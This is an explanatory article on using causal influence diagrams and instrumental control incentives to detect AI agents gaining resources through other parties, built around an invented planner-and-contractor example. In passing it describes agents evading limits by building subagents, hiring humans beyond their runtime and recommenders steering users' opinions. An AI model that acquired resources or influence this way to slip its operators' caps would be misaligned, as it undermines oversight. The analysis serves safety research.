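# Detecting indirect resource acquisition with causal influence diagrams and instrumental control incentives

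## What counts as acquiring resources indirectly, and how can a causal model represent it?

Indirect resource acquisition is a gain in another party's resources that an agent's behaviour causes or benefits from. The agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal. The other party may be a person, a firm or a second AI system, and the resources may be money, computing power, equipment or access. Such gains matter to AI safety because developers and operators often limit what an AI system itself may hold, with a spending cap or a fixed number of servers. These limits do not apply to a contractor who rents servers at the system's request.

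Causal influence diagrams are one tool for studying the problem before any gain has occurred. A diagram shows who decides what, what each decision affects and what each agent's reward depends on. An analyst can use it to work out whether the agent could do better by steering the other party.

### Limits on the agent, gains elsewhere

An agent can want resources without valuing them for their own sake. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that any agent with goals needs resources. Its main example is computing power, because an AI agent cannot run without it and can do more with more of it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes a benchmark called FrontierML that gives an agent a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training compute and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. The benchmark's developers found that stronger agents reliably produced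 better submissions when given a larger wallet. The wallet limits what the agent can spend, but it would not record extra compute that the agent persuaded someone outside the test to pay for.

Stuart Armstrong described the same gap for helpers that an AI system builds itself. His post *Tackling the subagent problem* points out that creating a powerful subagent, a second system with the same goal, is a solution for many of the goals an AI could have. It also tends to evade restrictions on the first system, such as a limit on the physical resources it uses or an order not to leave a certain space. Another post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, works through an example. A robot earns a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Glowing squares along the corridor would let it teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful, and a penalty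 applies whenever the robot's ability to reach a certain other goal changes. Alone, the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves away from the nearest glowing square. Once it has materials for a second robot, it can build one without changing that distance and then stand still forever, while the second robot walks to a glowing square and teleports to the button. The penalty never applies because it measures only the first robot's power. This constructed example concerns one family of penalties and involves no trained system, but the flaw does not depend on the details of the corridor.

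An agent can hire people to act for it without having to build anything. RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched in February 2026, lets software agents do this. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, an agent can use it to search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence of completion and release the payment. The survey notes that an agent can thereby buy physical presence or access beyond the technical boundary of its own runtime. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer after detecting that supplies were low.

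### Gaining, causing and benefiting

Saying that an AI agent "acquires resources through others" can mean that the other party gained resources, that the agent caused the gain, or that the agent benefits from causing it. Each claim needs separate evidence.

An invoice can establish that a contractor gained ten servers, but not that the agent caused the gain, because the contractor may have had its own reasons for acquiring them. To show that the agent caused it, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent behaved differently. To show that the agent benefits from causing it, we also have to ask whether the agent's behaviour would have served its objective less well if the contractor's holdings had not responded to that behaviour.

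Either claim can be true without the other. If the contractor would have rented the servers anyway, and the agent's task runs better on them, then the agent benefits from the servers but has nothing to gain by asking for them. Conversely, an agent's request may lead a contractor to rent servers that have no effect on anything in the agent's objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which supplies most of the definitions below, calls effects of this second kind side effects. It excludes them from what an agent has an incentive to control, even when every optimal policy produces them.

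Data from hiring marketplaces give weak evidence of who requested a task, but they don't show whether the request served an agent's objective. Knowing that would help predict what the agent will do next time. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 task listings from RentAHuman in February 2026 and found that 99 (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software, though they caution that a person can use those channels too. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from the end of May, nearly all from the same site, and found that 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. Users or platforms assign those labels, and YeckehZaare notes that they cannot show who designed a task or who benefited from it.

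### A planner and a contractor

A small example with fixed numbers makes all three claims computable. It is an illustration made for this reference and describes no real system.

A planner, which is an AI agent with no servers of its own, wants a task to succeed. It sends a contractor either a plain message or an urging one. Success is worth 1 to the planner and urging costs it 0.05. The contractor then rents ten servers or none. Contractors come in three types, and the planner cannot tell which type it is dealing with:

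- with probability 0.1, the contractor always rents;
- with probability 0.7, it rents only if urged;
- with probability 0.2, it never rents.

The task has two versions. In version A, it succeeds with probability 0.9 if the contractor has the servers and 0.6 if not, and the wording of the message affects success only through whether the contractor rents them. In version B, the servers make no difference, but an urgent message directly raises the probability of success from 0.63 to 0.84, perhaps because the contractor works more carefully after receiving it.

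### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, functions that determine each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the background factors, and their values determine every other variable. Everitt and colleagues take this framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and use a form in which each variable has its own background factor and these factors are independent of one another.

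In the example, the contractor's type is the background factor behind the servers. The function for the servers takes the message and the type as inputs and returns ten or zero. For the type that rents only if urged, it returns ten after an urging message and zero after a plain one. Success also needs a background factor, which can be thought of as the kind of task the planner faces. In version A, 60% of tasks succeed in any case, 30% succeed only with the servers and 10% fail in any case, which gives the success rates of 0.9 with the servers and 0.6 without them. In version B, 63% succeed in any case, 21% succeed only after an urging message and 16% fail in any case. Other splits could match the same success rates if servers made some tasks succeed and others fail. The splits given here are the simplest ones, assuming that neither servers nor urging ever does harm.

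An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its function with a constant and leaving all the other functions unchanged. Setting the number of servers to ten, for example, is usually written do(servers = 10). This is different from observing ten servers. If the planner has sent a plain message, someone who observes ten servers can infer that the contractor is the type that always rents, because no other type rents without urging. Intervening to give the contractor ten servers reveals nothing about the type, so the probability that this contractor always rents remains 0.1.

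Counterfactuals concern a case whose outcome is already known. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues compute them in *Causality: a brief introduction* by updating the background factors on the evidence, intervening, and then predicting. Suppose the planner sent a plain message, the contractor rented nothing, and we want to know whether urging would have made a difference. The evidence rules out the type that always rents, so the probability that the contractor is the type that rents only if urged becomes 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If we then set the message to urging and keep the updated probabilities, the contractor rents exactly when it is that type, so the probability that urging would have made a difference is also about 0.78. The actual and imagined cases share the same background factors, so the contractor is the same type in both but receives a different message.

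This still does not fully capture an agent acting *through* another party, because a message may affect the outcome by several routes, through the rental, through its own cost and perhaps through the contractor's diligence. One route can be isolated with a nested counterfactual, which is the value an outcome would take if one variable alone responded as though a different decision had been made. To compute it, we first find the value that variable would have had under the other decision, with the background factors unchanged. We then set the variable to that value, keep the actual decision everywhere else, and read off the outcome.

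Suppose the contractor is version A, who rents servers only if urged, and the task succeeds only with servers. If the planner urges, the contractor rents ten servers and the task succeeds. The planner's utility, the numerical measure of how well its objective is met, is then 1 minus a deduction of 0.05 for urging, or 0.95. The nested counterfactual keeps the urging message but sets the number of servers to what it would have been after a plain message, which is zero. The task fails, the deduction still applies, and the planner's utility is −0.05. One could write this quantity as U(urging, servers(plain)), where U is the planner's utility. It differs from the utility of simply sending a plain message, which is zero because there is no deduction for urging. One can also nest the other way round, combining a plain message with the servers that urging would have produced, in which case the task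 succeeds without the deduction and the planner's utility is 1.

Everitt and colleagues introduce nested counterfactuals with a content recommender whose posts influence both a user's opinions and the user's clicks. Their example is the click rate on one post if the user had the opinions that a different post would have produced. Statisticians had already used nested counterfactuals to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the outcome for a person who receives the treatment while the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without the treatment.

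A nested counterfactual combines values from two different hypothetical worlds. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) lists this as a key limitation, because no real-world experiment can observe both values for the same case. For instance, nobody can both urge and not urge the same contractor at the same moment. The answer in the example can be calculated because the functions are written out above, but for a real contractor it would depend on the model of the contractor that the analyst is willing to defend.

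### Influence diagrams, turned round

A structural causal model contains no decisions or goals. Those come from influence diagrams. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention of these diagrams to the mid-1970s and recall that they replaced unwieldy decision trees. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson recommend the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that people with no technical training can understand. The intended user was someone with a decision to make, who drew the choice, the uncertainties and the payoff, and used the diagram to help find the best option.

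Everitt and colleagues "invert the perspective" by using the diagram of a decision that a machine-learning system faces to predict what the system will do, assuming that training has made it good at optimising its objective. An adviser to the planner would use the diagram to work out whether urging is worth 0.05, while a safety analyst would use it to work out whether the planner will urge and what it would gain by doing so. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the approach as descriptive because, given a causal graph, it yields what the agent has an incentive to do. The result depends heavily on that graph and on the assumption that the system optimises well.

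The resulting diagram is a causal influence diagram (CID), which is a directed acyclic graph: a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. The arrows stand for causal relations. Chance nodes represent features of the environment, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to increase. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe a CID as representing an agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the constraints on its information.

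For the planner, the message is the decision node and the servers are a chance node. Success and the cost of the message are utility nodes, and the planner's utility is their sum. No arrow leads into the message, since the planner learns nothing about the contractor before writing. The other arrows depend on the version.

| Node | Direct causes in version A | Direct causes in version B |
|---|---|---|
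| Message (decision) | none | none |
| Servers (chance) | message | message |
| Success (utility) | servers | message |
| Cost (utility) | message | message |

Modelling the servers as a chance node assumes that the contractor is part of the environment and reacts to messages by a fixed rule. A contractor with its own goals would also need decision and utility nodes, as in Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces the development from those diagrams to the causal models in use today.

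The table contains no probabilities. Adding the functions and the distribution over background factors turns a CID into a structural causal influence model, or SCIM. A SCIM specifies a function for every variable except the decision. The missing function is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its decision from what it observes. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, to which interventions and counterfactuals apply as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives higher expected utility. A planner that observes nothing can either always send the plain message, always urge, or pick between the two at random.

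### The same choice in both versions

After a plain message, only the first type of contractor rents servers, so the servers appear with probability 0.1. After an urging message, the first two types rent them, so the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

| | Plain message | Urging message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the contractor rents | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected number of servers | 1 | 8 |
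| Probability of success, version A | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 |
| Probability of success, version B | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Cost of the message | 0 | 0.05 |
| Expected utility, both versions | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Urging is therefore the only optimal policy in both version A and version B, by the same margin of 0.16. A random mixture of the two messages would give a value between 0.63 and 0.79.

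The contractor also rents the same average number of servers in both versions, eight instead of the one that a plain message would have led to. The planner's message accounts for the other seven, so a method that attributes realised gains to the decisions behind them would give the same result for both versions. The planner never holds a server, so an auditor who checked its holdings would find the limit intact in both. If the auditor also recorded the number of messages, the rentals and the planner's average return, those figures would be identical too.

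But only the planner in version A has any use for the servers. In version B, it would urge just as readily if the contractor had no way to rent them. In both versions the other party gained and the agent caused the gain, so only the claim about benefit can distinguish them. We need a test that can be applied to the model before anyone sends a message, to tell whether a planner urges in order to bring about the rental or the rental is only a side effect.

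## When does an agent gain by controlling what another party does?

We can test whether the planner has any use for the contractor's servers by working out how much better it would do if it could set their number itself. Decision analysts call this gain the value of control.

### Value of control and what it overstates

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent's best expected utility is higher when it can choose both its own policy and the function that determines X than when it can choose only its policy. The agent may replace that function with any other function of the same inputs. This definition comes from Everitt and colleagues, who trace the concept to a 1986 paper by Shachter on influence diagrams.

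In version A, the planner would replace the contractor's renting rule with one that always rents ten servers. A plain message, which carries no penalty, would then succeed with probability 0.9, giving an expected utility of 0.9. The best the planner can currently achieve is 0.79, so the value of control is 0.11. In version B, the servers don't affect success, so the best expected utility stays at 0.79 and the value of control is zero.

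Value of control is misleading when the agent has no influence. In a further case, also made up for this reference, the servers help exactly as in version A, but the contractor ignores messages. It rents servers with probability 0.1, whatever the planner writes. Urging now loses 0.05 for no benefit, so the planner sends the plain message and succeeds with probability 0.63. If it could set the servers itself, it would succeed with probability 0.9. The value of control is 0.27, more than twice the figure for version A, although nothing this planner writes can change how many servers anyone holds. The figure is higher because value of control counts only the gain the planner can't already get, and in version A the planner can get most of the gain by urging.

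Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same objection in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, using the example of a chess program. The program would always do better if its opponent resigned immediately, so the resignation has positive value of control even when the program cannot cause it. Someone who used positive value of control to screen AI systems for indirect resource acquisition would flag every system whose task would go better if somebody else had more resources, which is probably most systems.

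### The instrumental control incentive

A better test would count only what the agent's own decision can achieve through the variable. Everitt and colleagues build one from the nested counterfactual. There is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable X, given the observations o, if for every optimal policy

E[U with X as it would be under d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the policy once the agent has observed o. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows the same policy after the same observations, but X takes the value it would have had if the decision had been d. Everything else, including any direct loss of utility from the decision, still follows from what the agent actually chooses. The planner observes nothing before it writes, so o drops out in its case.

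The 2021 definition does not specify which alternative decision d stands for. Carey and colleagues' paper, one of two preprints that the 2021 paper combines, gives the full condition, which is that for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some observations that can occur and some alternative decision. The condition cannot require a difference for every possible decision, because d could then be the decision that the policy makes anyway, and giving X the value it already has changes nothing.

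The alternative may vary between policies, which matters when policies tie. If the penalty for urging were 0.21 in version A instead of 0.05, both messages would yield 0.63 and every policy would be optimal. A planner that always urged would lose 0.21 if the contractor rented as it does after a plain message. A planner that always sent the plain message would gain 0.21 if the contractor rented as it does after urging. Both planners have the incentive, but showing this requires a different d for each.

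In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition with a hypothetical environment that contains two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility, there is an ICI on X. For the planner, this means writing two messages. The contractor consults a "rental message" only when deciding whether to rent. An "other-effects message" determines the planner's cost and, in version B, the contractor's diligence. The planner's expected utility for each combination is:

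| Rental message | Other-effects message | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urging | Urging | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Plain | Urging | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Urging | Plain | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In reality the planner has only one message, so it can choose only the rows where the two copies agree. The ICI test starts from the optimal policy, which is to urge in both versions, and changes only the rental message.

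### How much the rental is worth to the planner

In version A, that change lowers expected utility from 0.79 to 0.58. The contractor now rents with probability 0.1, so the task succeeds with probability 0.63, and urging still reduces utility by 0.05. Because expected utility changes and urging is the only optimal policy, there is an ICI on the servers.

The difference of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 comes from the case where the contractor rents servers only when urged and the task needs servers to succeed. This type of contractor has probability 0.7 and loses its servers in the comparison, which matters only for the 30% of tasks that need them. The comparison doesn't change whether a contractor that always rents or never rents has servers.

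In version B, changing the rental message makes the contractor rent fewer servers, but the urging still makes it work more carefully, and the planner's expected utility stays at 0.79. There is therefore no ICI on the servers.

Statisticians would call the 0.21 a natural indirect effect, which is the change in an outcome when the decision stays at a reference value and an intermediate variable responds as though the decision had been different. Everitt and colleagues note that an ICI corresponds to such an effect from the decision to utility through X, under all optimal policies. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates the idea with a firm that considers bluffing a competitor into believing it has taken some decision. The firm wants to know what the competitor's reaction would be worth without the other consequences of actually taking the decision.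 The planner's rental message is such a bluff when it differs from the other-effects message.

Pearl also shows that the total effect of moving from one decision to another equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of moving back. In version A, switching only the rental message from plain to urging adds 0.21. Switching the other-effects message back from urging to plain, with the rental message left at urging, adds 0.05. The total gain from urging is therefore 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16. In version B, the indirect effect is zero and switching the other-effects message back to plain subtracts 0.16, so the total gain is again 0.16, all of it from routes that bypass the servers.

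The size of an indirect effect can depend on the reference decision. In another variant of version A, a contractor who receives only a plain message leaves its servers idle, so the servers help only after urging. Adding servers would then gain the agent nothing if it sends a plain message, but the agent would still lose 0.21 if it urges and the extra servers are taken away. The ICI definition uses the decisions that an optimal policy makes, which here means urging, so the incentive is present under that definition. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) describes a measure from health research with the same structure. It leaves people's exposure to something harmful, such as smoking, at its natural level and changes only the intermediate variable to what it would have been without the exposure.

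### Resources spread over several parties

The definition does not depend on who holds the resource. X can be the agent's own computing power or a stranger's, provided that the decision can affect it. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), which extends the 2021 paper, gives an example in which the resource is the agent's own. Omohundro hypothesised in 2008 that advanced AI systems would seek computing power as a means to their other goals, and Carey suggests viewing this as an undesired ICI.

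Carey also restates the definition for a set of variables, all of which respond together as though the agent had decided differently. This matters when an agent deals with several suppliers. For example, two contractors might each rent servers if and only if the planner urges them to, and the task might succeed if and only if at least one of them has servers. Urging still reduces the planner's utility by 0.05, so the planner urges and gets 0.95. If only one contractor behaves as it would after a plain message, the other's servers are enough and the planner still gets 0.95, so there is no ICI on either contractor's servers alone. If both behave as they would after a plain message, the planner's utility falls to −0.05. There is therefore an ICI on the pair, which an analyst would miss here by testing the contractors one at a time.

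### What the graph alone can establish

These calculations need probabilities, which an analyst often lacks. Everitt and colleagues prove that the analyst can answer part of the question from the graph alone. A causal influence diagram with one decision *admits* an ICI on X if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. This is the case if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

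The first half of the proof shows that there can be no incentive without a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, then either no directed path runs from the decision to X, or none runs from X to a utility node, because if both existed, they could be joined to form one.

- If the decision has no path to X, fix the background factors at any values. X then comes out the same whatever the agent decides, so giving it the value it would have had under d leaves it as it was.
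- If X has no path to a utility node, it may respond to the decision, but no utility node depends on it. Setting X to any value leaves utility unchanged.

In both situations, utility stays the same for every setting of the background factors. Its average after any observations is therefore also the same, and the two sides of the definition are equal. This holds whether or not the policy is optimal, so if the graph is right, a missing path means that the effect through X is zero even for a badly trained agent.

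For any graph that does have such a path, the other half of the proof constructs a model with the incentive. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility node at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and utility falls to 0. No stricter rule based on the graph alone could therefore be correct, since it would rule out the incentive in a graph for which this model is a counterexample.

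The model in the second half is artificial and shows only that the incentive is possible. Whether a particular model has the incentive depends on its functions and probabilities. In the planner's diagrams, version A has an arrow from servers to success and version B has none, so the graph alone rules out an ICI in version B. But an analyst who did not know whether the servers helped would have to draw that arrow, along with one from the message directly to success. Both versions fit this larger graph, because a function need not depend on every input. The larger graph therefore admits an ICI on the servers, although only the model for version A has one. Similarly, each of the two interchangeable contractors lies on a path to success, but the model has an ICI only on the pair.

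Paths of this kind will be common, because they require only that an agent can influence someone else's holdings and that those holdings might affect its task. The graph is most useful for systems in which a designer has deliberately removed one of these links. In other systems, the analyst has to estimate how strong the links are.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the criterion to such a designed system. Its training method rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, and leaves out rewards that arrive later. The paper concludes from the diagram that the agent has an ICI on the current state, reward and approval but not on later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an ICI on the later ones too. The paper informally describes an ICI as present when the agent could get higher utility by controlling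 a variable directly, but that describes value of control. The difference does not affect the conclusion about later states, which have no path to the reward for the current action and so have neither an ICI nor positive value of control. It would matter for the contractor who ignores messages, where the servers have positive value of control but no ICI.

The definition also covers only one decision, while real agents make more than one. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, it has an ICI on the second, since that digit now decides whether the lock opens. If it sets the first digit to 8, it has no such incentive, because the second digit makes no difference. Similarly, a planner that first asks for servers and then chooses where to send its task gains from the servers only if it goes on to use them. Carey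 therefore distinguishes incentives that hold whatever the agent does at its other decisions from those that hold only for some policies. An analyst can still use the graph to rule out either kind by treating the other decisions as chance nodes and checking for a path from the decision in question.

### The content recommender

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to their content recommender, whose objective is clicks. The posts it shows affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want it to make the user more predictable by showing polarising material.

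All the variables other than the decision have positive value of control in some model with this graph, including the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. This is because each has a directed path to utility, even after removing information that an optimal policy can ignore. But the recommender cannot change what the user thought before it showed any posts. Only the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on a path from the posts to utility. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on those later opinions. The paper suggests that this incentive might arise if emotional users click more predictably, since the recommender could then get more clicks by first showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

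The path from posts through opinions to clicks has the same form as the path from message through servers to success. In both, the agent benefits by changing something about another party. The published argument relies only on the graph and includes no measurements of how posts affect opinions or how opinions affect clicks. It therefore shows that a recommender of this design could have the incentive, but not whether any deployed one does. The paper also proposes a different objective that would remove the path.

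### More resources or fewer

An ICI requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so it doesn't establish that an agent has an incentive to increase another party's resources. The agent may instead benefit from keeping those resources down, or may leave them alone because the drawbacks of influencing them outweigh the benefits.

The first possibility arises in a version of the example where the contractor's servers hinder the planner's task, perhaps because the contractor uses them for jobs that compete for the same network connection. The task now succeeds with probability 0.6 if the contractor has servers and 0.9 if not. The planner can send a plain message or a discouraging one, which subtracts 0.05 from its utility. The contractor always rents with probability 0.1, rents unless discouraged with probability 0.7, and never rents with probability 0.2. A plain message gives the planner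 an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. A discouraging message gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.82, so the planner discourages the rental. If the contractor still rented as it does after a plain message, the planner would get 0.61. There is an ICI on the servers, with the same difference of 0.21 as in version A, but this planner gains by leaving the contractor with fewer resources.

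The second possibility arises in version A if the utility lost by urging rises to 0.30. Urging would then yield 0.54, so the planner sends the plain message and gets 0.63. It does nothing to obtain more servers, but there is still an ICI on the servers because the planner's utility would be 0.84 if the contractor rented as it does after urging.

To find an incentive for acquisition, the analyst has to fix a baseline decision in advance and compute two signed quantities. One is the agent's gain through the resource, which is its expected utility minus what it would get if only the resource were as under the baseline. The other is the change in the resource itself, compared with the baseline. With the plain message as the baseline, the three cases come apart:

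| Case | Optimal message | Gain through the servers | Change in expected servers | ICI on the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Urging | 0.21 | +7 | yes |
| Version A, urging costs 0.30 | Plain | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Servers get in the way | Discouraging | 0.21 | −7 | yes |

The agent gains by causing the other party's resources to increase only in version A, where urging has its original cost. If contractors differed more than they do here, averages could hide opposite changes in different types, and comparing the figures type by type would be safer. A positive result also does not establish whether the agent acts *for the sake of* the resources, which is a question about its intention.

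The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Suppose that version A also gave the planner the option of sending no message, and that no contractor rents without receiving one. Silence would yield 0.6, so urging would remain optimal. With silence as the baseline, the comparison also removes the servers of contractors that rent after either message, and the gain through the servers rises from 0.21 to 0.79 − 0.55 = 0.24. Neither figure is more correct. The plain message is the more natural baseline if the operator expects the planner to send a neutral request as part of its job, while silence suits a planner whose job doesn't include contacting the contractor.

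The graph does not determine the sign or size of these quantities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results do not help compare the strength of different incentives, and their later post leaves measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

### Servers gained as a side effect

In version B, there is no ICI on the servers, yet urging leaves the contractor with seven more of them on average. An operator who is worried about the total computing power a system causes others to gather therefore has little reason to be reassured by the absence of an ICI. Carey makes the same point about recommenders. If the posts that change users' opinions are also the ones users would have preferred to click on anyway, a recommender that aims only at clicks would change people's opinions without benefiting from the change.

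Carey's thesis introduces the *impact incentive* for such effects. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a way to measure distance between values of a variable, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on the variable if every optimal policy, in at least one setting of the background factors, moves it further than the threshold from the value it would have under the baseline policy. (As printed, the definition covers only variables that the decision cannot affect. This looks like a slip, since an agent could never move such a variable and the accompanying theorem requires the opposite.)

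Here the baseline policy is the plain message, and distance is the difference in the number of servers. In versions A and B, the contractor that rents only if urged ends up with ten servers instead of none. There is an impact incentive for any threshold below ten, and the average distance over all types of contractor is seven. The result is the same in both versions because the distance doesn't depend on whether the planner has any use for the servers. If the contractor ignores messages, the distance is zero.

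The graph test for an impact incentive is correspondingly weaker. It requires the variable and some utility node to both be downstream of the decision, but it doesn't require a path from the variable to that utility node. If the variable is not downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal agent need not depart from it. When both are downstream, a model that copies the decision along both paths produces the incentive, much as in the proof for the ICI. Version B passes this test because the message has one arrow to the servers and another to success.

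However, a distance doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. A planner that discourages a rental changes the contractor's holdings by seven servers on average, the same as a planner that urges one. An analyst using impact incentives to look for acquisition therefore has to check separately whether the holdings went up.

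## What does it show if the agent adapts to the other party's circumstances?

So far the planner has sent every contractor the same message because it knows nothing about them. Agents that deal with people usually know something about them, such as a budget, a job title or a remark about money. An agent that presses some people and leaves others alone may be picking out those who can obtain resources for it. We can conclude this only if we find that the other party's circumstances affect what the agent does and, separately, that the agent gains through what the other party acquires.

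### What the planner gains by knowing

Suppose, in an extension of version A made up for this reference, that half of all contractors have a credit line. These contractors come in the same three types as before, in the same proportions. The other half cannot borrow and never rent. The planner sees whether a contractor has a credit line before it writes, and its expected utility is:

| | Plain message | Urging message |
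|---|---|---|
| Contractor has a credit line | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Contractor has none | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The best policy is to urge the contractors who have a credit line and send the others a plain message, which yields 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.695. A planner that could not see who has a credit line would have to treat everyone alike. It would urge everyone, which yields 0.67, because urging no one yields only 0.615. Seeing who has a credit line therefore adds 0.695 − 0.67 = 0.025.

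This difference is called the *value of information*. It is the best expected utility with an observation minus the best without it. Everitt and colleagues credit the concept to a 1966 paper by Howard. To test whether a variable the agent does not observe has positive value of information, the analyst adds an arrow from it to the decision and checks whether the best expected utility rises. This works only for variables that the decision cannot affect, because otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle. For example, the planner cannot observe the number of servers before sending the message that influences it.

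The planner saves 0.05 whenever it doesn't urge a contractor who could not have rented servers, which accounts for the whole 0.025. Contractors rent four servers on average with or without the observation.

If credit lines are rare, however, the same information increases what contractors acquire. Urging everyone is worthwhile only if 0.21 times the share of contractors with a credit line exceeds 0.05, which means a share above about 24%. If only 2% have one, a planner that can't tell which contractors they are urges no one. A planner that can tell urges that 2%, who then end up with eight servers on average instead of one. The value of information is only 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032, so information with a small average value to the agent can still have a large effect on the few people the agent singles out.

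### From useful information to a response

Value of information has the same flaw as value of control, because it counts benefits the agent cannot obtain. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defined an agent as having an "observation incentive" for a variable whenever observing it would raise the maximum expected utility. Carey and colleagues objected that a pilot would then have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

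The *response incentive* counts only what actually reaches the decision. A policy responds to a variable X if, for some value x and some setting ε of the background factors,

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

Here D(ε) is the decision that the policy makes in that setting, and D_x(ε) is the decision it makes after the intervention do(X = x). There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. The agent chooses its policy before the intervention, so the decision can change only if the policy already provides for the change. The example has one optimal policy, and under it the planner switches from urging to a plain message if we cancel a contractor's credit line, so there is a response incentive on the credit line.

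A response incentive requires *every* optimal policy to respond, which excludes arbitrary habits. If urging cost 0.21, the two messages would be equally good for contractors with a credit line, and a planner could choose between them by the colour of the contractor's letterhead and still be optimal. Another optimal policy would ignore the letterhead, so the letterhead would have no response incentive.

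The agent can have a response incentive on X without observing X. Suppose a contractor's credit score determines whether it gets a credit line, and the planner sees only the credit line. Lowering the score removes the credit line, which changes the planner's message, so there is a response incentive on the score. Showing the planner the score as well would not improve its decision, because the score affects renting only through the credit line.

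Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and hence the grade, while gender has no effect on grades. An optimal predictor therefore responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs, and ignores gender, which is. The paper proposes removing the response to race by withholding the high school from the predictor. Likewise, if an operator hid only the credit score from the planner, the planner would still choose the same contractors.

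### Reading the incentive off the graph

As with control, an analyst can use the graph to rule out some response incentives without knowing the probabilities. The first step is to discard observations that cannot help the agent, using a test called d-separation. This test shows whether one variable could carry information about another once certain variables are known. The analyst traces every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether each path is blocked.

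- In a chain such as score → credit line → servers, the score carries information about the servers until we know the credit line. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path. The same holds for a common cause: if a credit line leads contractors both to rent servers and to pay invoices early, early payment tells us nothing more about the servers once we know about the credit line.
- Where two arrows meet, the rule is reversed. Suppose a directory publishes a rating of each contractor that depends on its credit line and on how lenient the rater is. Leniency by itself tells us nothing about the credit line. Once we know the rating, it does, because a good rating from a strict rater is better evidence of a credit line than the same rating from a lenient one. The path is blocked until we know the rating or something that the rating affects.

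If the known variables block every path, they *d-separate* the two variables.

An observation is *requisite* if the decision and the other observations do not d-separate it from the utility nodes that the decision can affect. The credit line is requisite because its path through servers to success stays open. If the planner sees both the credit line and the score, the score is not requisite. If the planner sees only the rating and the rater's leniency, both are requisite, although leniency has no effect on renting.

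The *minimal reduction* of the graph is the graph without the arrows into the decision from observations that are not requisite. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. For a planner that sees both the score and the credit line, the arrow from score to message disappears, but the path from score through credit line to message remains, so the graph still admits a response incentive on the score.

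The first half of the proof relies on the fact that an agent loses nothing by ignoring observations that are not requisite, so at least one optimal policy uses only the requisite ones. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, no intervention on X can change what that policy does, and one such policy is enough to rule out the incentive. For the second half, the paper takes any graph that has such a path and constructs a model in which useful information reaches the decision along it and every optimal policy has to use that information.

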